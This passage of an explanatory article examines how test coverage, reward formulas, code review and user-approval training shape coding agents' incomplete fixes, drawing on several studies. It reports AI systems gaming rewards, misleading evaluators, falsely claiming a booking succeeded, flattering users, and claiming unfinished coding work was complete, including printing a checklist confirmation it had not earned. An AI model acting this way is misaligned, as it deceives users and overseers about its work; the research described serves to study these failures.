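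The "close enough" grader resembles tests that accept patch A, because both give full reward for a partial success, which leaves the model no incentive to improve further. But Egashira and colleagues planted one error that applied to every problem, so a model that learned to exploit it once could do so everywhere. The gaps in ordinary tests vary, and a wrong program that passes on one of Zhang's exercises usually doesn't help on the next.

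Real repair tasks resemble one or another of these situations depending on whether an agent can pass many loose tests with a single habit. Fixing only the reported case could be such a habit. Developers often write their tests around the case in the issue, so an agent that reliably fixes that case will pass on many unrelated projects. A regression, by contrast, usually breaks something specific to one program. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the regression rate stayed flat, with the new tests rejecting about 19% of passing patches on the 143 tasks throughout training. This therefore doesn't show that the rate of incomplete fixes would also stay flat.

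### Credit for each requirement

Training can also reward completeness directly. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. All three work at Surge AI, which sells training data and built the tasks. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to change an existing project, and in the other 700, it had to produce something in a command-line environment.

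Each task came with a specification that listed requirements separately, including edge cases and anything that had to stay the same. The agent never saw the tests for the requested behaviour. The reward was

$$R(p) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(p)\right) \times \frac{f_1(p) + \dots + f_n(p)}{n}$$

The product is the earlier pass/fail reward, now applied only to the $m$ pass-to-pass tests. The fraction is the share of the $n$ checks on the requested behaviour that the agent satisfied, where $f_j(p)$ is the result of check $j$. An agent that meets 3 of 12 checks without breaking anything gets a reward of 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing test gets 0. The 700 command-line tasks had no pass-to-pass tests, so a regression could reduce the reward to 0 only on the other 1,000 tasks.

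Partial credit helps on hard tasks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing every test, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. The model would learn nothing from those groups with a pass/fail reward, but partial credit still gives higher scores to the attempts that passed more tests.

The next table shows the main reward schemes applied to the shop's patches. "All points" means the tests cover all six required changes and both kinds of protected behaviour.

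| Patch | Pass/fail, the shop's two tests | Pass/fail, all points | Share of changes only | Surge's reward, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invoice page only | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B: stored totals still wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C: export format broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only Surge's reward ranks patch B above patch A and gives patch C zero. But it gives a patch with one small regression the same score as a patch that does nothing, and it can only detect regressions that the tests cover. If the shop had no test of the export format, patch C would get the full reward.

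Mehta and colleagues trained the model on each task about once, then compared it with its earlier version on six outside benchmarks. They ran each benchmark once and used published scores for two of the baselines.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: bugs and features in real projects | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE: new features in real projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
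| Terminal-Bench 3: harder command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4: a revision of version 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon: whole systems built over hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, and the overall gain is too large to attribute to chance. Some individual results are weak. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain means the model solved five tasks instead of one. SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to ordinary repair, had the smallest gain.

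The earlier model's 83 failed runs on DeepSWE were often close to complete. The median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the runs broke no existing test, so the model left something out more often than it broke something. To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the earlier model failed a task and the trained model succeeded. They describe four new habits in the trained model.

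The trained model was more likely to meet every requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a framework for web services. The earlier model built nearly all of it, but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test.

The trained model also based its own tests on the specification. In a task about default values for function parameters, the earlier model supported only unnamed functions and tested only those. The trained model started with the specification's example, which used a named function, and then tried several other forms.

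The trained model took more care to preserve what already worked. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the earlier model deleted two components that it had been told to keep. The trained model noted what had to stay before it started editing.

When a task provided no correct answer to compare with, the trained model made one. To test a program that unpacks compressed files, it first wrote a program to compress them, so that it could check whether a file was unchanged after being compressed and unpacked. The earlier model sometimes tested its work against data built on the same mistaken assumption as the work.

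These habits would prevent many incomplete repairs. They didn't come from working longer, since the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. But the evidence for the habits is weaker than the evidence for the scores, because Mehta and colleagues looked mainly at tasks that only the trained model had solved, where the successful run will almost always look more thorough than the failed one. To show a general change in habits, they would need to compare what the two models leave out on all the tasks, including those that both fail.

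No control run used the same tasks with a looser reward, so the improvement could have come from the partial credit, the penalty for regressions, the unusually clear specifications or practice on good tasks of any kind. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks are worth buying, although the benchmarks come from other organisations.

The specifications told the agent what to change and what to preserve, so the reward taught it to complete a list it already had. The shop's owner, by contrast, supplied only one wrong invoice. An agent that carries out 20 written requirements may still not think to look for refunds or old database entries. Rewarding it for looking would require tasks that describe a symptom and tests that cover everything else the symptom implies, including changes the agent could discover only by searching the project.

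### What the experiments say about cause

In Surge's experiment, a model trained only on final results became better at finishing tasks, so such training doesn't always produce narrow work. The effect depends on what the tests cover and how the reward combines them, as the invoice example also suggests.

It is still unknown whether loose tests cause agents to leave repairs incomplete, because none of these experiments isolates their effect. *Arctic-SWE* varied the tests while keeping the tasks fixed, but measured only the share of benchmark tasks solved. Zhang graded the results with better tests, but on exercises too small for a change to have distant consequences. The SWE-Gym experiment used real projects and repeated its runs, but its extra tests checked for regressions rather than incomplete repairs.

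Researchers could get a more direct answer by testing the two models from *Arctic-SWE*, without any further training. They could list in advance everything a complete fix requires for each of a set of new bugs, give the bugs to both models, and compare what each leaves undone on those that both can fix completely when asked. Testing the untrained model as well would show whether training with loose tests increased the omissions or merely failed to correct them.

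## What a diff shows a reviewer and what it leaves out

Before a patch becomes part of a program, another programmer usually reads it as a diff and either approves it or asks for changes. This step, called code review, could catch consequences that the tests miss. But a diff contains only the lines that the patch changes, plus a few unchanged lines around them, so it leaves out any code elsewhere that should have changed but didn't.

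In the invented shop, the diff for patch A might look like this, with a plus sign marking each new line:

```diff
  total = round_total(subtotal + tax)
+ if currency == "JPY":
+     total = round(total)
  show_on_invoice(total)
```

A reviewer can see that ¥1,098.90 will become ¥1,099, as the owner asked. None of the visible lines is wrong.

To find what is missing, the reviewer would have to ask why the total had decimals and open the shared function, `round_total`, which is in another file. Searching for its name would turn up refunds, the export, the receipt e-mail and the tax report. It would miss the old totals, because the database stores only the numbers, not calls to the function. To find those, the reviewer would have to trace where the shop saves each total on the day of sale.

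Patch B's diff gives a stronger hint because it shows an edit to a shared function, and an experienced reviewer will ask what else calls that function. Patch C breaks one of the accounting program's rules, and that program's code may not be in the same project. Patch A's diff gives a reviewer the least reason to look further, even though the patch leaves the most work undone.

### What reviewers find difficult

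*How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?* (Tao, Dang and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 180 developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft, who found it difficult to tell whether a change was complete and whether it would break other components. Programming environments could already list every reference to a function, but reviewers weren't getting the full benefit of this.

The same problem came up in a much larger survey fourteen years later. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, asked 1,355 developers what they found hard about reviewing changes to several files. The most common answer was understanding the overall impact of the change, especially when the important context was outside the modified files. Some reviewers couldn't find where a function was called. One described doing roughly the work patch A would require, copying the whole branch into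 an editor to trace references, and called it slow and tedious.

Both surveys record what reviewers find difficult, but not how often they miss something. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) states that reviewers struggle to predict side effects on distant modules, but it supports this by citing a 2013 survey of analysis techniques by Li, Sun and colleagues, not a study of reviewers.

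Some evidence comes from build systems, the scripts that turn source code into finished programs. Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *Understanding the Implications of Changes to Build Systems*, found that 77% of the sets of changes they studied affected parts of the build system that the programmer hadn't edited. In the median case, 95.5% of the affected commands were in unmodified files, so a diff would have shown almost none of them. Wen, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *BLIMP Tracer*, used the review tool to display which products a patch would affect. In their study, 45 developers identified those products faster and more accurately with this display. Ordinary code may have fewer distant effects than build scripts, which exist to connect the parts of a project.

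### Bugs that reviewers can see

Reviewers also miss many faults that the diff does show. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short files. The researchers had planted one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, contrary to a comment just above the code. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the shipping cost wrong.

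| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. Some later papers misreport this as a 64% lower chance. The difference for the other bug could easily be due to luck. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most of them believed the order had not affected what they found.

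Overall, reviewers found each bug about half the time, and 30 of the 106 found neither. The files were small, and a reviewer could recognise each bug without leaving its file. Fregnan and colleagues had deliberately kept links between distant files to a minimum. An omitted caller should be harder to notice, since it isn't in the list of files. Fregnan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Baum and colleagues found that working memory was associated with detecting defects spread across several places, but only weakly with detecting other kinds.

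File order matters less in project histories. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7% of files listed first were later involved in bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. The measure is loose, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy, and the study can't show that the order caused the difference.

Rahman and colleagues also found that files that received review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so comments on a diff are poor evidence that the reviewers checked everything. Pull requests with very few files had higher bug rates than those with about ten. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context to judge it. Another possible reason is that many small changes are urgent repairs to code that was already unreliable.

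### Maintainers reviewing agents' patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how agents' patches fare in human review. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counts every patch that had failed them as rejected.

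METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub and decided whether to accept it or request changes. They knew some patches came from people and some from AI, but not which. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write any.

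Maintainers can reject good work too. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all patches, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

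Minor objections alone don't explain the gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and results were similar when it counted every patch rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable. But individual standards do affect the size of the gap, which after adjustment was 18 points on scikit-learn and 43 on pytest, where one person made all the decisions.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

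Each rejection had one main reason. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't properly resolve the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant the patch caused a regression. "Code quality" covered wordy code, poor style and departures from the project's standards.

Many rejections were for code quality alone, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure missed consequences. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many of the rejected patches failed to fix the underlying problem, so the gap isn't mostly a matter of taste either.

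The mix also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

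None of these categories is specific to incomplete fixes. A maintainer who noticed that patch A left refunds wrong would probably reject it for core functionality. One who only disliked the special case for yen on the invoice page would choose code quality, and one who read only the diff might accept the patch. The study can therefore miss the omissions that a diff doesn't show. Telling maintainers that a patch had passed its tests may also have made them less inclined to look for functional faults.

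The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. So it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It also warns that it studied only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and that maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches.

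The models are now old as well: the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Later models have come close to a perfect score on the same benchmark, but the study can't show whether acceptance has risen as quickly. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, though that estimate is imprecise. With only the leading model of each period included, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a much larger margin of error.

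METR's earlier and much smaller *Research Update* (2025) looked at work that tests rarely cover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Of the 15, the four that had passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation, but only one had a fault in its main function. Four patches are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

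### Rewarding patches that resemble the developers'

A developer's diff can also serve directly as a training signal. SWE-RL, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, doesn't run any tests. It compares the text of the model's patch with the text of the developers' patch and pays a reward between 0 and 1 according to how similar they are. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. The comparison comes from Python's standard library and works out as

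$$r = \frac{2M}{P + R}$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the lengths of the model's patch and the reference patch, and $M$ is the amount of text that matches.

Suppose the shop's developers wrote a complete repair of 30 lines, in which 5 lines correct the shared function and 25 recompute the stored totals. The table shows the formula's results for several patches, using whole lines instead of characters to keep the arithmetic simple.

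| Patch | Lines | Lines that match | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the developers' | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| C: same, plus one line that breaks the export | 31 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Same, plus 15 lines correcting the manual | 45 | 30 | 0.80 |
| B: shared function only | 5 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Complete repair, written differently | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| A: invoice page only | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

One clear advantage of this reward is that it distinguishes between patches A and B, which both pass the shop's two tests. B scores well above A on similarity, and recomputing the stored totals raises the score even though no test checks them. Training with this reward therefore encourages a model to make untested changes, provided that the developers made them too.

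But the reward weights each change by its length, regardless of its importance. Patch C loses only 0.02 for breaking the export. A longer patch would also lose very little for omitting a small but essential edit, such as the change from `int` to `unsigned int` that completed the XFS repair.

The formula also determines when it pays to attempt more. Suppose a model has written a patch with reward $r$ and is considering $k$ more lines, of which it expects a share $q$ to match the developers' text. The extra lines raise the expected reward if

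$$\frac{2(M + qk)}{P + R + k} > \frac{2M}{P + R}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{r}{2}$$

Patch B has a reward of 0.29, so extending it raises the expected reward if more than about 15% of the new lines are likely to match the developers' lines. Even for a nearly perfect patch, the threshold is only about 50%. The reward therefore discourages edits that the developers are unlikely to have made or worded in the same way, even when those edits are necessary, but it doesn't generally discourage larger repairs. A model can lose reward for recomputing the old totals with sound code if the style is unexpected.

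The reward also measures a fix only against the developers' patch. If the shop's developers had stopped at patch B, B would earn 1.00 and the complete 30-line repair would earn 0.29. A model that included changelog and documentation updates with its fix would lose reward if the developers had committed theirs separately. Reviewers usually approve reference patches by reading diffs, so any omission they overlook becomes part of the standard for training.

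### Rewards from models that read diffs

A language model judge could avoid the dependence on wording. It could recognise a complete repair written in an unfamiliar way, and penalise patch C for the broken export. In 2025 METR asked how well such judges could replace tests on work that is hard to check automatically, but didn't test this.

The evidence so far suggests that models judge patches poorly. The models that graded patches for 1Password often disagreed with human reviewers and usually missed an error that was also in their reference fix. An agent trained on such grades would earn full reward for repeating the error.

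Models that assist human reviewers may also direct their attention to the wrong problems. According to Kamalı and colleagues, a 2025 study by Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems, but not a larger number of serious ones. A reward with the same bias would teach an agent to tidy the lines it had changed rather than look for other lines that needed changing.

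Researchers have few ways to measure whether reviewers notice missing changes. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 14 datasets on understanding and analysing code changes from before the era of large language models, and only one since. Newer datasets mostly test whether a model can write review comments, and Khan and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover the wider impact of a change.

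The judge's choice would depend heavily on how much of the code it has access to. A model given only the issue and the diff has the same four lines of patch A as a human reviewer and cannot find the other callers. A model that can search the project could open `round_total` and find all four. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same judge patches A and B, with and without access to the rest of the code, and checking how often it prefers B.

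## What training on user approval teaches

If a test suite covers only the invoice page, patch A and a complete repair earn the same reward. Training on user approval can give patch A the higher reward, because the person judging may prefer it.

Preference training usually starts with comparisons. A person, or a model standing in for one, sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the first model to score well on the predictions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

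$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Suppose many shop owners compare patch A with a complete repair by looking at a corrected invoice and the agent's message. If they can't tell the two apart, they choose each half the time and both get the same score. If 60% choose patch A, perhaps because it arrived sooner or came with a shorter explanation, its score is 0.41 higher, and training favours it even though it leaves refunds wrong.

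### Approval before the consequences appear

An owner who has just received a repair can only rate what they believe about it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as a difference between two expected values. In simplified form:

$$\text{rating now} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad \text{rating later} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the repaired program, $U(s)$ is what that state is worth to the user, and $P(s)$ is its actual probability. The user's estimate of that probability, $b(s)$, depends partly on the agent's message. An agent can therefore raise the immediate rating by improving either the program or the user's opinion of it, but it can raise the later rating only by improving the program.

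Suppose a complete repair is worth 1 to the shop's owner and patch A is worth 0.2. The owner sees a correct invoice, reads that yen totals are fixed, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the repair is complete. The owner's immediate rating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92.

| Repair and message | Rating now | Rating later |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A, "yen totals are fixed" | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Patch A, with the remaining faults listed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
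| Complete repair, "yen totals are fixed" | 0.92 | 1.00 |

With immediate approval, the agent gains nothing by finishing the repair and loses 0.72 by admitting that it didn't. With the later rating, it gains an extra 0.80 by finishing and loses nothing by the admission. Some owners would reward frankness, and a programmer who runs the code would form a better estimate than an owner who looks at one invoice.

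In software, the later rating may come long after the fix. Cursor can retrain its agent on users' reactions within hours, but in Li and Paxson's study of security patches, incomplete fixes typically went about six months before a follow-up, and regressions about one month. Even a slower approval signal would therefore probably penalise regressions more reliably than incomplete fixes.

Liang and colleagues tested how delaying feedback affects shopping advice. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with a larger model playing the customers. The simulated customers gave one version feedback straight after the conversation, and gave the other feedback only after learning a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. The simulated outcomes could be inaccurate, but the chatbot couldn't bias them in its own favour.

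The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. In the table, the value of a decision runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

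| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Value of decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. One model trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that televisions met a requirement when they didn't.

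An agent can mislead a user with true statements, which is called paltering. Telling the user that the invoice now shows ¥1,099 would be paltering if the agent knew that refunds were still wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared models before and after RLHF on shopping advice. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked, including paltering, had become more common. The increases were smaller on political questions, at about 4% for paltering.

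The shopping experiments involved one hidden fact that a purchase soon reveals. The consequences of a repair are harder to simulate because somebody has to think of them first. For example, a simulated month without refunds wouldn't reveal the refund fault. But a developer needn't imagine every outcome, because the shop could run the repaired program on last year's orders and show the owner the results before asking for a rating.

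### Programs that pass a reviewer's own tests

An earlier experiment came closer to repair work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, each of which had 34 tests on average. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they observed how people judged programs and imitated that. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests for a problem, which were the ones the untrained model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

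Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both times, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

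The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, even though training had used different tests. In one example, the trained model's program looked correct to the evaluator but passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on testing and less on reading.

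Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which for programs meant passing every test. Those models improved at their tasks and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This comparison is close to a direct test of the hypothesis, and its result conflicts with Zhang's Python exercises, where loose tests did almost no harm. One likely reason is that Zhang's loose tests already rejected most wrong programs, while the two easiest of 34 tests in Wen's study leave far more unchecked. Both studies used short, self-contained programs with no other callers to update.

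The other half of the 2024 study has held up less well. A model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. Under these conditions, a model can do little except guess and argue persuasively.

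Chandna and colleagues reran one version of this task with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the reward rising while correctness fell. They then cut the passages again, keeping the newer model and their revised prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text. The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check long passages either.

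The person judging a repair usually can't see the source. The shop's owner doesn't read code, for example, while the agent can read all of it. Neither team tested a model that had the source with a judge who didn't. In each run, the model and the judge either both had the full passage or both lacked it.

The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw. The training set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions because they were too long, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics didn't rerun this task, so the result has been neither replicated nor overturned, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

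### A booking that never happened

An agent's user often can't see its individual steps. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a booking assistant in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A simulated user asked for a ticket, and the assistant called a booking tool, which returned an error the user couldn't see. If the assistant mentioned the error, the user tended to give negative feedback. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and retrained the model on those with the best and worst feedback.

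The assistant learned to falsely claim that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it discouraged the user from travelling or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

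In another setting, where simulated users sought advice on personal problems, only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity barely changed. A coding agent might likewise learn to list unfinished work only for users who read diffs, though the experiment didn't include coding.

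The results are limited because the users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and a real traveller would eventually notice that there was no ticket. The experiment shows that training can teach an agent to exploit such feedback when it exists, but it doesn't estimate how often real users punish an agent for admitting a failure.

### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

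Real users' feedback contributed to a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

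OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the update did well on general tests of behaviour. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they could easily miss a fault caused by training the model to earn those ratings. A company that trained a coding agent on how often users accept its patches, then used acceptance rates to judge the new version, would have the same problem.

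OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses more generally how preference data can bias a reward and so change a model's behaviour. Neither source discusses incomplete fixes.

### Approval from model judges

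Developers often use a model to approve or reject responses, because human judgements are slow and expensive. In one common method, the judge checks each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not.

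In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained models' answers to a separate set of questions.

On medical questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

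Yang and colleagues attribute the split between the two scores to reward hacking, because the scores would have moved together if the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors may also have changed as the answers did. Many of their criteria were general, such as being well organised, and recurred across questions. A model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on every question, whatever the answer contains.

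Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's scores for the largest model by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science, averaged over the last 200 steps. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

This experiment is more relevant to an agent's account of a repair than to the repair itself. Both judges used the same criteria, so the study measured undeserved credit for meeting those criteria. It couldn't detect a consequence that the criteria left out, and removing criteria at random can't add a missing one. Even if the shop's rubric included updating every caller, a judge that read only the agent's message might mark this as done because the agent said it was. Medical answers also can't be run like a program,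 so the size of the drop can't be used to predict what would happen with code.

### Unfinished work that the report leaves out

An incomplete repair does less damage if the agent says in its final report what is missing. If patch B came with a note that the old totals still needed recomputing, the shop's owner would know to ask for that work or warn the clerks. But an agent can only report gaps it knows about, so an honest agent that never searched for other callers would still describe patch A as a full repair.

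Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes both kinds of omission in his April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The post draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, he found that Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of the work and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip difficult parts whose absence wasn't obvious. When it set up some new machines, the installation script reported errors, but the agent told him the job was done.

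In Greenblatt's most detailed example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert an existing codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at certain points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed.

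In its report, the agent called this an additive approach that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions and use the new ones everywhere. It left that unfinished too, again without saying so. One reader of the post described the same pattern in Opus 4.6, which had never finished such a change for them when more than about 100 places called the old function.

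Instructions to be thorough helped only partly. Greenblatt required the agent to complete a checklist and print a sentence confirming this before stopping, but it sometimes printed the sentence without completing the checklist. It also cited time limits that didn't exist. A separate reviewing agent caught many of the gaps, but misleading write-ups fooled some reviewers. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once.

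These are one heavy user's impressions, without counts or a comparison group. Greenblatt points out that he gives agents unusually hard, long and autonomous tasks, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary code.

His explanation is more speculative. He suggests that models have learned to seek apparent success, mainly because training rewarded it on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader penalises a visible failure more than an omission, a model scores higher by skipping part of the task without saying so. He attributes the behaviour to habits that worked in training, not to a deliberate plan. In the asynchronous example, the agent may also have avoided changing the old tests because training had penalised that as cheating.

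Greenblatt had no access to the training, so he couldn't compare a model before and after it. Some of his observations also fit a simpler explanation. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, perhaps because older set-ups cut off a run when the context ran out, and the attempt failed. Training would still have caused this behavior, but through a limit on length rather than a grader's approval.

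Readers of the post raised other objections. One argued that current models don't take strategic steps to hide their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't take steps to hide them. Others pointed out that employees also exaggerate their achievements, or that many of the failures could come from a lack of ability. Another found that Claude did better after simple encouragement, such as describing a newly discovered problem as progress, which suggests that the state of the conversation matters as well as the training. One reader thought the post was too cautious, because everything in it is consistent with models doing whatever training would have rewarded.

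The admissions are useful evidence, but they don't show whether the agent knew about the gap when it wrote its report. A direct question also prompts the agent to look again, so it might have overlooked the old functions while working and found them only when asked.

A reader also objected that much of the work that is hard to check at first gets easier to check later. After six months, users' complaints and follow-up requests show which work still works well, and companies could train on that information. This remedy is the same as waiting for the later rating, and it might work well for unfinished repairs that users eventually notice. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year. He expected them to last longest on work that even experts struggle to judge.

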